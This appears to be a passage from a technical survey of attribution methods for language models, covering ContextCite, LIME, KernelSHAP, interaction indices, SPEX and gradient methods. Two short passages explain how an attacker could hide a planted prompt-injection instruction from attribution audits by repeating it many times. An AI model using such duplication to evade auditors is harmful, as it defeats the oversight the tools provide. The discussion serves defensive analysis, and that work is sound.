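LASSO can work with very few masks. A context of 98 sentences has 99 unknowns, counting the baseline, so ordinary regression can't find a unique answer from 32 masks. LASSO can still estimate them approximately if only a few sentences matter, because it favours solutions in which most coefficients are zero. In theory, the number of masks it needs grows in proportion to $k \log d$, where $d$ is the number of sentences and $k$ is the number that affect the response. Going from 100 sentences to 1,000 would multiply the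 number of masks by only 1.5 if $k$ stays the same.

The evidence that few sentences matter is incomplete because it comes from a leave-one-out test, which misses sentences that repeat each other. Cohen-Wang and colleagues counted a sentence as relevant if removing it alone changed the probability of a statement by a factor of two or more. Their other check is more convincing. They used the surrogate to predict the results of masks it had not been fitted to, and with a small number of masks, LASSO had lower errors than ordinary regression. They expect a linear surrogate to break down when many sentences contain the same information, and advise users to hold back a few masks to test the fit.

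In the ContextCite paper's own comparison, ContextCite found sentences with a larger effect on the response than KernelSHAP did, especially with few masks. The two methods average over different contexts, so their results would still differ somewhat even with unlimited masks.

### How the choice of masks changes the scores

A regression can emphasise a mask by drawing it often or by giving it a large weight. *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* (2022) makes use of this to describe KernelSHAP as an ordinary unweighted fit to masks drawn with probabilities proportional to the Shapley weights. To compare methods, then, one should multiply how often each mask comes up by the weight it receives. For a 20-word text, the total emphasis divides up like this:

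| Method | At most 4 words removed | 5 to 15 removed | 16 or more removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| LIME, default weights | 40.3% | 57.9% | 1.8% |
| KernelSHAP | 32.6% | 34.8% | 32.6% |
| Uniform masks | 0.6% | 98.8% | 0.6% |

The KernelSHAP row leaves out the full and empty texts, which KernelSHAP matches exactly. Only about one in 52,000 uniform masks removes exactly one word, compared with one in 20 for LIME, so uniform masks almost never test a small change.

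Leave-one-out belongs in the table because it too is a regression, as Covert and colleagues point out. Keep only the full text and the $n$ masks that remove a single word, and drop the penalty. That leaves $n+1$ results and $n+1$ unknowns, so the surrogate can match every result exactly if

$$b_0 + \sum_{j} b_j = v(N) \qquad \text{and} \qquad b_0 + \sum_{j \neq i} b_j = v(N \setminus \{i\}) \ \text{ for every } i.$$

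Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

$$b_i = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\}),$$

which is the leave-one-out score. No other coefficients have zero error, and any positive weights on these masks give the same answer. Using the empty text and the single words instead gives $v(\{i\}) - v(\varnothing)$, the effect of each word alone.

Seen this way, leave-one-out fits its own data perfectly but has no information beyond that data. For "not bad", its baseline is 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −0.2, so it predicts a probability of −0.2 for the empty text, where the model outputs 0.5. For the two words of praise, it predicts 0.85 for the same empty text.

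LIME's bandwidth moves it along the same scale. As the bandwidth shrinks, masks that remove one word come to outweigh all the others, and with enough samples the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores. Mardaoui and Garreau plot the coefficient of "came" in one review, and it is negative at a bandwidth of about 0.1 but positive above 0.2. They know of no principled way to choose the bandwidth. An interaction between words is enough to produce such a reversal. For example, "bad" in "not bad" scores 0.3 with leave-one-out and −0.05 with all four masks, and both scores are correct because they measure the word's effect over different sets of contexts.

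The methods differ most clearly in how they divide up joint effects. Suppose five words produce an effect of 1 only when all five are present. Leave-one-out gives each word the full 1. With uniform masks, each word gets 1/16, the chance that the other four are all present. Each word's Shapley value is 1/5, the chance that it comes last of the five in a random order. The five scores add up to 5 for leave-one-out, 5/16 for uniform masks and 1 for Shapley values.

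Now suppose the effect is 1 if at least one of $k$ duplicate words is present and 0 otherwise. Leave-one-out then gives each copy 0. With uniform masks, a copy matters only if the other $k-1$ are all missing, which happens with probability $1/2^{k-1}$. When words are added in a random order, only the first copy has an effect, and each copy is equally likely to be first, so the Shapley value of each is $1/k$.

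LIME's way of drawing masks gives something in between. The formulas of Mardaoui and Garreau imply a score of about $6/\big((k+1)(k+2)\big)$ for each copy in a long text if all the masks have equal weight. (LIME has to treat each copy as a separate feature for this to apply, as it does with different words that mean the same thing.)

| Number of copies | Leave-one-out | Uniform masks | LIME's masks, equal weights | Shapley |
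|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.3 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.2 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.002 | 0.05 | 0.1 |

By default, LIME gives more weight to nearly complete texts, in which another copy is usually still present. This lowers its scores for two, three and five copies to about 0.37, 0.17 and 0.05.

This matters when an attacker hides a planted instruction from leave-one-out by pasting it twice. Uniform masks would give each copy half of the effect, so an auditor would probably notice it. But with ten copies, each would get only 0.002, and LASSO might well set that to zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues found that ContextCite ranked a planted instruction first more than 95% of the time, but their tests planted it only once, and repeated copies would be a harder test. Shapley values are the safest of these scores here because the copies' scores always add up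 to the whole effect, although each copy's score still shrinks as the attacker adds more.

Covert and colleagues generally favour Shapley values because they divide up the whole joint effect, but they accept that the choice may depend on the use. An advantage of scores from uniform masks is that merging two words into one feature gives it the sum of their scores. With three duplicates, each scores 0.25, and a feature made of two of them scores 0.5. The Shapley value of the merged feature is also 0.5, but the two words' separate values add up to 0.67. Scores from uniform masks may therefore suit someone who isn't sure whether to count "not bad" as one feature or two.

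Tests on random masks won't settle which method is better, because they favour regression. A regression that weights all the masks equally minimises the squared error over them, so no other additive surrogate can have a higher $R^2$ on those masks. Leave-one-out has the same kind of advantage when the test removes a single word.

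## Reporting combinations of words

When words interact, no set of single-word scores can predict the model's output for every mask, whatever weights the regression uses. The alternative is to score combinations as well, with one number for "not", one for "bad" and a third for the two together. The third number is the interaction, which is 0.7 for "not bad" and −0.35 for "superb" with "wonderful". With the interaction included, the explanation accounts for the whole prediction:

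| Text | Empty text | First word alone | Second word alone | Interaction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "not", "bad" | 0.5 | −0.1 | −0.4 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| "superb", "wonderful" | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.35 | 0.95 |

Adding up only the entries whose words are present gives the output for the other masks too. The entries also distinguish the two classifiers that both had regression coefficients of 0.25 and −0.05, because the interaction is 0.7 in one and 0 in the other.

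### Interactions in longer texts

In a longer text, the interaction between two words depends on which other words are present. If $T$ is the set of other words kept, the interaction between words $i$ and $j$ is

$$\Delta_{ij}v(T) = v(T \cup \{i,j\}) - v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T \cup \{j\}) + v(T).$$

The interaction between two words is positive when the presence of one increases the effect of adding the other. In a 20-word text, each pair has 262,144 interaction values, one for every selection of the other 18 words. An interaction index combines these values into a single number, much as a Shapley value averages the effects of one word.

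The interaction between two words can depend on the other words in the review. For example, Mardaoui and Garreau's restaurant rule returns 1 if a review contains "food", or both "about" and "everything". The interaction between "about" and "everything" is 1 in a review without "food", but 0 in a review with it, because the output is already 1.

Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal (2019), in *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index*, add the words one at a time in random order, measure the interaction of each pair in the context of the words that came before both, and average the results over the orders. "Food" comes before both "about" and "everything" in a third of the orders, so the pair "about" and "everything" scores 2/3. Each single word's score is its effect on its own. The scores of all the words and pairs add up to the joint effect of the whole text, which an older measure, the Shapley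 interaction index, does not guarantee. If five words produce an effect of 1 only when all five are present, the older index gives each of the ten pairs 1/4, a total of 2.5, while Shapley-Taylor gives each pair 1/10.

Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar (2022), in *Faith-Shap*, extend the regression behind KernelSHAP instead. They keep its weights and constraints but add a coefficient for every pair, which counts towards a prediction only when both words are present. The restaurant rule comes out differently under the two indices:

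| | Shapley values | Shapley-Taylor | Faith-Shap |
|---|---|---|---|
| "food" | 2/3 | 1 | 7/6 |
| "about" | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| "everything" | 1/6 | 0 | 1/6 |
| "about" with "everything" | none | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| "food" with "about" | none | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| "food" with "everything" | none | −1/3 | −1/2 |
| Largest error on any mask | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

The scores in each column add up to 1. Both indices show that "about" and "everything" work together and that "food" makes them unnecessary, which the Shapley values can't show. Neither index fits every mask exactly, because the rule also has an interaction among all three words. Adding a score for the triple would make the fit exact, with 1 for "food", 1 for the pair "about" and "everything", and −1 for all three words.

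The two indices can even disagree about the sign of an interaction. Tsai and colleagues imagine 11 people working on a task that needs at least two of them. When two or more work, each person contributes 1 and each pair loses 0.1 through friction. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091, close to the 1 and −0.1 in the description. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0, since nobody achieves anything alone, so the pairs must account for the whole payoff of 5.5, at +0.1 each. Tsai and colleagues regard the positive score as a defect, but it isn't absurd, because the first two people to arrive raise the payoff from 0 to 1.9. As with LIME's bandwidth, the sign depends on how much weight the index gives to nearly empty contexts.

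On real text, both indices find combinations that a reader would recognise. Dhamdhere and colleagues found that the negation in "Aficionados of the whodunit won't be disappointed" accounted for 0.778 of the total change in the classifier's score. They also found a less obvious interaction between "crisp" and the "A" before it. "A" had almost no effect on its own, and they suggest that the classifier gave "crisp" more weight because it came at the start of the review. Tsai and colleagues explained the predictions of BERT, a small language model, on the first two sentences of film reviews. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each had a negative score, but their interaction was 0.818. In a review containing "the only good element", "only" and "good" each had a positive score, but their interaction was −0.375.

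Combinations of words are difficult to report because there are so many of them. A text of $n$ words has about $n^d/d!$ groups of $d$ words when $n$ is much larger than $d$, so for a fixed $d$ the number of groups grows as $n^d$. A 100-word text has about 79 million groups of up to five words, and doubling its length multiplies that number by more than 30. A regression needs a coefficient for each group. LASSO can work with fewer masks than coefficients, but the fit still has to include every coefficient.

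Exact values are harder still to compute, since they require the output for every mask. *TT-FSI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) computes exact Faith-Shap scores for 20 features in under 10 seconds, but it starts from the outputs for all the masks, just over a million. Dhamdhere and colleagues first chose a few influential words with a single-word method, then looked for interactions only among those. This selection may miss a word like "bad" in "not bad", whose effects in different contexts nearly cancel.

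### SPEX: finding the large terms without listing them all

Kang and colleagues designed SPEX (Spectral Explainer), released in February 2025, to find the important groups in texts with up to about a thousand features. They start by rewriting the value function as a sum of parity terms:

$$v(S) = \sum_{T \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, F(T).$$

Every group of words $T$ has a number $F(T)$. The sum adds this number if the text contains an even number of the group's words and subtracts it if the number is odd. This is a form of the Fourier transform, which engineers use to split a sound into pure tones. The formula for each term is

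$$F(T) = \frac{1}{2^n}\sum_{S \subseteq N} (-1)^{|S \cap T|}\, v(S).$$

For "not bad", the four terms are 0.425 for the empty group, −0.125 for "not", 0.025 for "bad" and 0.175 for the pair. When both words are present, the two single-word terms change sign and the pair's term does not, so the output is 0.425 + 0.125 − 0.025 + 0.175 = 0.7. Multiplying the single-word terms by −2 gives the equal-weight regression coefficients, 0.25 and −0.05. Multiplying the pair's term by 4 gives the interaction, 0.7. In a longer text, four times a pair's term is the pair's interaction averaged over all selections of the other words.

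Parity terms are harder to interpret than interactions but easier to estimate. Isolating the joint effect of ten words directly requires adding and subtracting 1,024 outputs, and the small errors in each can add up to a large one. Kang and colleagues say that an earlier method of theirs, which estimated joint effects directly, failed in practice for this reason. A parity term is an average over outputs, so small errors stay small. SPEX estimates the parity terms first, then converts them into interactions or Shapley values.

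There are still $2^n$ terms, so SPEX relies on the assumption that only a few of them are large and that the large ones involve few words, usually fewer than five. If this is true, one can choose masks that measure many terms at once and then work out which terms are large.

One can picture eight switches generating the masks, each controlling a random half of the words. Flipping a switch removes those of its words that are present and restores those that are absent. The switches have 256 possible settings, which give 256 masks. In "Her acting never fails to impress", flipping a switch reverses the sign of the parity term for the group "never" and "fails" if the switch controls exactly one of the two words, and otherwise leaves the sign unchanged.

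When several groups respond to the same switches, these 256 outputs determine only the sum of their terms. In effect, the masks sort all the terms into 256 bins, and the outputs give the total in each. If few terms are large, many of the bins that contain a large term will contain only one large term.

To identify the group behind that term, SPEX runs the 256 masks again with a fixed set of words reversed in every mask. If the total in a bin changes sign, the group has an odd number of words in the reversed set. For example, reversing "never" and "acting" would change the sign for "never fails", but reversing "never" and "fails" would not.

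Reversing one word at a time would identify any group, but it would take $n$ repeats. Far fewer are enough if the group is small. If the group is a single word out of 63, six repeats will find it, one for each binary digit of the word's position in the text. For larger groups, Kang and colleagues take the sets from a BCH code, a type of error-correcting code developed to recover messages sent over noisy channels. The number of repeats grows in proportion to $t \log n$, where $t$ is the number of errors the code can correct.

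The small terms in a bin act as noise and can make SPEX misread a sign. In the decoding step, each word in the group counts as one error, and so does each misread sign. Kang and colleagues set $t$ to 5, so the basic decoder can identify a pair despite three misread signs, but it can identify a group of five words only if no signs are misread. They also use a second decoder, which considers how clear each sign was and can sometimes exceed this limit.

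Some bins contain two large terms, and these usually can't be decoded at first. SPEX uses three independent sets of switches because two groups that share a bin in one set will probably be in different bins in another. Once SPEX identifies a term, it subtracts that term from its bin in each set. This may leave a single large term in a bin that had two, and SPEX repeats the process until it finds no more. A long text can require tens of thousands of masks.

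"Her acting never fails to impress" has only 64 masks, few enough to test them all, but it shows why reporting combinations is useful. Single-word methods give positive scores to both "never" and "fails", which makes "fails" look like praise. SPEX reports the two words as a combination.

A harder example is a modified version of the trolley problem, a puzzle about whether to divert a runaway trolley to save five people. In this version, the trolley is already heading away from them. GPT-4o mini, an OpenAI model from 2024, was asked whether the statement "You should not pull the lever" is true and wrongly answered "false" 92.1% of the time. Shapley values attributed the error to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found an interaction among both occurrences, "pulling" and "lever". Kang and colleagues suggest that the model had learned the original puzzle too closely.

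*Identifying interactions at scale for LLMs* (Butler, Kang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by substituting synonyms. Replacing "trolley" with "tram" or "streetcar" made little difference, while replacing all four words reduced the failure rate to nearly zero. This supports the combination over the single-word explanation. The evidence would be stronger if replacing only "pulling" and "lever" had little effect, since those two words might account for the change on their own.

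### ProxySPEX: using smaller groups to find larger ones

Butler and colleagues reduced the number of masks by adding a third assumption, that when the parity term for a group of words is large, the terms for smaller groups within it tend to be large too. For example, a large term for three words suggests large terms for pairs of those words. To test this, they dropped one word at a time from each group with one of the largest terms and counted how often the smaller group's term was also among the largest. The rate was consistently above 80% for samples from a film-review task and an image-captioning task.

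Part of this pattern comes from using parity terms. Suppose two words have an effect of 1 together and no effect separately. The parity terms are then 0.25 for the empty group, −0.25 for each word and 0.25 for the pair, so they are all the same size. So a high rate doesn't mean that each word in an important group matters by itself.

The pattern is still useful, because decision trees can exploit it. ProxySPEX draws masks uniformly, as ContextCite does, and fits gradient boosted trees to the outputs. Gradient boosted trees are a series of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors that the previous ones left. A tree represents an interaction by splitting on whether one word is present, then splitting on another word within each branch.

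For "not bad", the average output is 0.3 without "not" and 0.55 with it, so splitting on "not" first improves the tree's prediction. Splitting each branch on "bad" then reproduces all four outputs. But if the output were 0.9 with both words or neither and 0.1 with just one, the average would be 0.5 in both branches, whichever word the tree split on first. Neither split would improve the prediction, so in a long text the tree might never include the pair. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that boosted trees do worse when large interactions don't contain smaller ones.

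Once the trees fit well, a short calculation gives their parity terms exactly, with no more model calls. ProxySPEX keeps the largest terms and can refit them to the original outputs if that improves the predictions. Butler and colleagues found that about 200 terms predicted the outputs as well as the full set, for both film reviews and image captions. ProxySPEX needs roughly a tenth as many masks as SPEX.

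*Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) describes a successor, ProxySHAP, which computes the chosen interaction index directly from the trees. ProxySPEX first discards the smaller parity terms, keeping enough to cover at least 95% of the sum of the squared terms. Keeping more terms brings its results closer to ProxySHAP's but makes the conversion much slower. Both methods depend on how well the trees approximate the model.

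### PolySHAP: fitting combinations but reporting single words

Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, use interactions for a different purpose. They fit a regression with interaction terms and then convert the result back into one Shapley value per word. If $c_i$ is the coefficient of word $i$ and $c_T$ is the coefficient of a group $T$, the word's score is

$$\phi_i = c_i + \sum_{T \ni i} \frac{c_T}{|T|},$$

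where the sum runs over the groups in the regression that contain the word. Each group's coefficient is shared equally among its words. In "not bad", the interaction of 0.7 gives 0.35 to each word, so "not" gets −0.1 + 0.35 = 0.25 and "bad" gets −0.4 + 0.35 = −0.05. The restaurant rule works the same way. "Food" has a Faith-Shap score of 7/6 and is in two pairs that score −1/2 each, so it gets 7/6 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 2/3.

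PolySHAP estimates the same Shapley values as before, so its output doesn't show which words interact. But it is more accurate than KernelSHAP when there are too few model calls to try every mask. KernelSHAP fits a purely additive surrogate, and any interactions in the sampled outputs distort its coefficients. Across tables, images and 14-word excerpts from film reviews, Fumagalli and colleagues found that adding pairs made the estimates more accurate and that adding triples improved them further. The regression needs more masks than coefficients, which limits how many terms can be added. A 14-word text has 105 words and pairs, or 469 terms when triples are included.

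They also proved that KernelSHAP can give the same Shapley values as PolySHAP with pairs, without fitting the pairs itself. This holds if KernelSHAP runs every mask together with its complement, which keeps exactly the words that the mask removes, and if there are enough masks for PolySHAP to fit the pairs.

Parity terms help to explain why. A mask and its complement either both keep an even number of a pair's words or both keep an odd number. The pair's term therefore cancels when one output is subtracted from the other, as does the term of any group with an even number of words. This doesn't affect the Shapley values, which depend only on the terms of odd-sized groups. In practice, PolySHAP is therefore worth the extra work only when it includes triples.

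### Reading a list of combinations

SPEX and ProxySPEX report which words interact, but their output is harder to use than a highlighted sentence. One word can appear in dozens of groups, with positive scores in some and negative scores in others. Kang and colleagues say that going through interactions by hand can be slow, and Butler and colleagues list this among the limitations of ProxySPEX.

The sign of an interaction is also easy to misread. Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu (2020), in *How does this interaction affect me?*, give the example of "bad" and "awful" in a negative review. Each word lowers the score, but the second lowers it less than the first, so the interaction is positive. A user who sees that positive number may think the classifier took the words as praise. Similarly, the interaction between "superb" and "wonderful" is −0.35, which a user may read as criticism.

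Tsang and colleagues propose using the interaction only to detect which words belong together. They measure each pair's interaction twice, once with all the other words present and once with none, and merge any pairs that share a word. They then score each group by its joint effect, the output for those words alone minus the output for an empty text, which is probably what most readers expect the score to mean. The joint effect is 0.2 for "not bad" and 0.45 for "superb" with "wonderful".

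This produces a short list of separate groups, but merging loses detail. In the restaurant rule, all three pairs interact in one context or the other, so the method puts "food", "about" and "everything" into one group with a score of 1. The user can no longer see that "food" is enough by itself.

Checking combinations against human judgement is difficult too. Kang and colleagues compared the groups that SPEX found with sentences that people had marked as necessary for answering a question. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (2026) objects that these annotations don't show how the sentences combine. A match is evidence that SPEX found the right sentences, but it can't confirm that the model combined them the way SPEX reports.

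### Whether a few combinations are enough

Researchers have found that only a few interactions are large in the models and texts they have tried, but this may not hold for others. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that SPEX can fail when it doesn't. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026), a study of how further training changes language models, provides some independent support for the pattern. It reports that a small fraction of interactions were relatively large and the vast majority were close to zero.

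The number of large terms also depends on the scale of the value function, since words that don't interact in logits may interact in probabilities. It depends on the type of term too. An effect that needs five words can be written as one joint effect or as 32 parity terms, each 1/32 as large.

As with ContextCite, users can check the assumption for a particular text on held-back masks. If a surrogate with few terms predicts the model's outputs on those masks well, the missing terms can't matter much for masks of that kind, though they may matter for others. For example, if an attacker pastes a planted instruction ten times and any one copy is enough, its effect is spread over 1,023 parity terms, each about a thousandth the size of the whole effect, and SPEX would probably miss them all. Missing them would barely increase the prediction error on random held-back masks, because only one in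 1,024 removes all ten copies.

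## Using gradients instead of removals

Removal methods run the model once for every mask, while gradient attribution can score every word with one forward pass and one backward pass.

A language model doesn't work on words directly. It first converts each word into its embedding, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers, and everything after that is arithmetic. Calculus therefore gives the rate at which the output would change if any of those numbers changed slightly. For a word $i$ with embedding $e_i$, these rates make up the gradient

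$$g_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i},$$

which is a list as long as the embedding. Here $f$ is the model's output, such as the logit of a class or the log-probability of a response. Backpropagation, the algorithm that developers use to train neural networks, computes the gradients for all the words in a single backward pass.

### From gradients to scores

There are two common ways to turn a word's gradient into one number. The plain gradient method takes its length, $\lVert g_i \rVert$, also known as the L2 norm. Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient by the matching entry of the embedding and adds up the results:

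$$g_i \cdot e_i = \sum_d \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_{i,d}}\, e_{i,d}.$$

*Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) explains the difference with two investments. One pays back $1.05 for each dollar and the other pays back $10. Someone who puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second ends up with $115,000. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. Multiplying the gradients by the amounts invested gives $105,000 and $10,000, so most of the money came from the first. Explaining a prediction usually requires the second calculation, which shows how much each input contributed.

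Gradient times input also has a sign, so it can separate words that support the output from words that oppose it. The length of the plain gradient can't do this because it is never negative.

In *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP* (2015), Li, Chen and colleagues tried plain gradients on three sentiment classifiers, using absolute values instead of lengths. In "I hate the movie", "hate" stood out in all three. But in "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network had high gradients only in the second clause. It still classified the sentence as very negative, and it confidently labelled the second clause as positive on its own. The network must therefore have relied on "I hate the movie", though its gradients hardly showed this.

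Gradients have two advantages over removal. They are faster to compute, because the number of passes through the model doesn't depend on the number of words. They also require running the model only on the original text, whereas the output for a sentence with words removed may partly reflect how unnatural the sentence has become. However, the user needs access to the model's weights to compute gradients.

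Removal methods can also avoid broken sentences, but this takes more computation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues, 2026) compares the probability of the response given the full prompt with its average probability when other tokens replace one of the prompt's tokens. The average weights each replacement by how likely it is in that position, and the exact formula covers the model's whole vocabulary.

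### How gradients approximate leave-one-out

Suppose we remove a word by setting its embedding to zero. A first-order Taylor expansion estimates the new output by following the slope at the original text in a straight line, which gives

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } e_i = 0) \approx g_i \cdot e_i.$$

The left side is the word's leave-one-out score when a zero vector replaces the word, and the right side is gradient times input. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes gradient times input this way. For a placeholder with embedding $b$, the right side becomes $g_i \cdot (e_i - b)$. Deleting the word instead of replacing it also shifts the later words by one position, which the formula does not account for.

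Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, used this approximation to choose which words to remove from questions and sentences. They report getting the same words as when they ran the model with each word removed. However, they were looking for the least important word at each step, and most users want to find the most important ones, for which this result is not direct evidence.

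Ancona and colleagues give an exact version of the formula. Let $g_i(\alpha)$ be the gradient of word $i$ when we shrink its embedding to $\alpha e_i$ and leave the other words alone. Then

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } e_i = 0) = e_i \cdot \int_0^1 g_i(\alpha)\, d\alpha .$$

Leave-one-out depends on the average gradient as the word fades out, while gradient times input depends only on the gradient at the start, where $\alpha = 1$. The two methods agree if the gradient stays about the same as the word fades. Ancona and colleagues found that the two methods agreed closely in some simple image classifiers.

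The approximation fails when the output is saturated, or has levelled off. Suppose "superb" is the only word that matters in a review and adds 4.6 to the logit, raising the probability of "positive" from 0.5 to 0.99. Removing it lowers the probability by 0.49. But the slope of the probability with respect to the logit is $p(1-p)$, which is about 0.01 at this point, so gradient times input gives the word a score of only about 0.05.

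Using the logit as the output fixes this example, because both methods then give 4.6, but it can't fix saturation inside the network. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At an input of 2, the gradient is zero, even though setting the input to zero would lower the output by 1.

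Gradient times input can also greatly overstate the effect of a removal. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives the example of a unit that outputs 0 until its input reaches 10 and then outputs the excess. At an input of 10.1, the output is 0.1, so removing the input can change the output by only 0.1, but gradient times input gives 10.1.

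These errors come from curvature. Carrying the Taylor expansion one step further gives

$$f(x) - f(x \text{ with } e_i = 0) = g_i \cdot e_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\, e_i^{\top} H_i\, e_i + \dots,$$

where $H_i$ holds the second derivatives with respect to the word's own embedding. The extra term grows with the square of the change. It would be negligible for a slight adjustment to an embedding, but removing a word wipes out the whole embedding.

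$H_i$ doesn't involve the other words, so interactions don't cause the gap between the two methods. Gradient times input has the same trouble with interactions that leave-one-out has. To see this in the two small examples, let $a_1$ and $a_2$ be the strength of each word, from 0 for absent to 1 for present. The simplest formula that matches all four probabilities for "superb" and "wonderful" is

$$f = 0.5 + 0.4a_1 + 0.4a_2 - 0.35a_1a_2 .$$

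With both words present, the slope in either direction is 0.4 − 0.35 = 0.05, which equals the leave-one-out score. For "not bad", the same calculation gives 0.6 and 0.3, which are also the leave-one-out scores.

Redundant words can therefore make both methods fail. Shrikumar and colleagues describe a network whose output equals the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, and then stays at 1. If both inputs are 1, removing either one changes nothing, and both gradients are zero. The gradients match the effects of removal exactly, but neither method gives credit to the inputs that produced the output.

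### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method starts from a baseline, an input that is supposed to carry no information, and moves all the words from the baseline to their real embeddings together. It averages the gradients along the way. If $b_i$ is the baseline embedding for word $i$, the score is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (e_i - b_i) \cdot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial e_i}\big(b + \alpha(e - b)\big)\, d\alpha .$$

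In practice, one averages the gradients at evenly spaced points. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were usually enough to get within 5% of the exact value, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. Each point takes a forward and a backward pass, so on a short sentence, integrated gradients may need more passes than leave-one-out.

The scores add up to $f(x) - f(b)$, the difference between the outputs for the text and the baseline. Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. Users can check whether they have used enough points by comparing the sum of the scores with $f(x) - f(b)$.

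Saturation matters less because the path includes points where the output is still rising. In Shrikumar and colleagues' network, the gradient is 1 until both inputs reach one half and 0 after that, so each input gets 0.5. In the formula for "superb" and "wonderful", the slope is $0.4 - 0.35\alpha$ when both words have strength $\alpha$, so each word gets the average, 0.225. "Not" gets 0.25 and "bad" gets −0.05.

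All of these are Shapley values. The two methods agree on formulas like these for texts of any length, because both divide each joint effect equally among the words that produce it. But a real network may respond to words at half strength quite differently from such formulas. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. For inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley values are one half each. They say that preferring either answer seems somewhat subjective.

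Papers often present integrated gradients as the only method that meets a list of reasonable requirements. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that each proof of this claim fixes the type of method and the path in advance. Sundararajan and colleagues note that Shapley values also meet their requirements if averaging over several paths is allowed. The proofs are a reason to prefer the straight path to other single paths, but they don't show that it gives a better account of the model.

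The choice of baseline is a bigger practical problem. For images, Sundararajan and colleagues use a black picture. For text, they recommend setting every embedding to zero, which they admit isn't a valid input. They justify this by saying that training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Integrated gradients avoids sentences with missing words, but the points along its path aren't valid inputs either, because no word has an embedding halfway between "superb" and zero.

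The method can still produce useful findings. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to a classifier that predicted what kind of answer a question called for. As expected, the scores highlighted "how many" in questions about numbers. They also highlighted "charles" as a sign of a yes-or-no question, a coincidence like the "Posting" that LIME highlighted in newsgroup posts.

Shrikumar and colleagues introduced a faster alternative, DeepLIFT. It makes a single backward pass, in which it replaces the slope of each unit with its average slope between the baseline and the input. Ancona and colleagues found that it usually came close to integrated gradients, except in networks such as LSTMs that multiply signals. Sundararajan and colleagues object that DeepLIFT can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

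Ancona and colleagues also compared how well the methods predict the effects of removing different numbers of inputs. They zeroed random sets of inputs and checked whether the sum of those inputs' scores tracked the change in the output. Leave-one-out did best on the smallest sets and got steadily worse as the sets grew, while integrated gradients was better at capturing joint effects. On a shallow film-review classifier, all the methods gave the same results because each word acted almost independently of the others.

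### Tests with a planted answer

A test that removes words favors methods that also remove words. A fairer way to compare them with gradient methods is to set up a case where the right answer is known and check which methods find it.

Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, did this by shuffling the sentences of newsgroup posts and joining them together ten at a time. If a classifier says that one of these hybrid documents is about electronics, the top-scoring word ought to come from an electronics post. In a second test, a network read the beginning of a sentence and predicted whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Here the top-scoring word should be the subject. The table shows how often it was the right word, with the range across five networks in the first test and four in the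 second:

| Method | Hybrid documents | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 25–79% | 19–63% |
| Gradient times input | 59–89% | 56–81% |
| Integrated gradients | 60–89% | 78–90% |
| DeepLIFT | 78–89% | 85–91% |
| Leave-one-out, deleting the word | 54–82% | 79–81% |
| Leave-one-out, zeroing the embedding | 60–82% | 85–91% |
| LIMSSE | 83–89% | 62–67% |
| Random word | 19–22% | 27% |

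(The gradient and removal rows use the unnormalised class score. For DeepLIFT, the researchers adapted the backward pass to networks with gates.)

Neither gradients nor removals were better overall. Gradient times input was about as good as leave-one-out on the hybrid documents but worse at finding subjects, and integrated gradients closed most of that gap. The plain gradient did badly, which Poerner and colleagues attribute to its lack of a sign. That explanation makes sense for hybrid documents, which contain many words that support some other class.

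Leave-one-out's lowest result was 54%, on an LSTM. This rose to 77% when Poerner and colleagues deleted seven words at a time and averaged over all the windows containing a word. Redundancy would produce this pattern.

LIMSSE, the researchers' own variant of LIME, fits a regression to extracts of up to six words instead of random masks. It did best on the hybrid documents, but at finding subjects it was no better than always choosing the last word before the verb, which was right 66–67% of the time. A six-word extract can't show how the network uses a subject ten words away from the verb.

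The planted answers were imperfect. A positive review may contain a negative sentence, and in "few if any events in history", the word "few" is a fair clue that the verb is plural even though it isn't the subject. These flaws make the exact percentages hard to interpret, but they should matter less when comparing methods.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) had firmer control over the answer because they trained the classifiers themselves. They invented new words, inserted them at random positions in real texts, and set the labels by a rule. In the simplest version, one new word determined the label. In the other two, the label depended on a pair of words or on their order. Adding these examples made the training data 20% larger.

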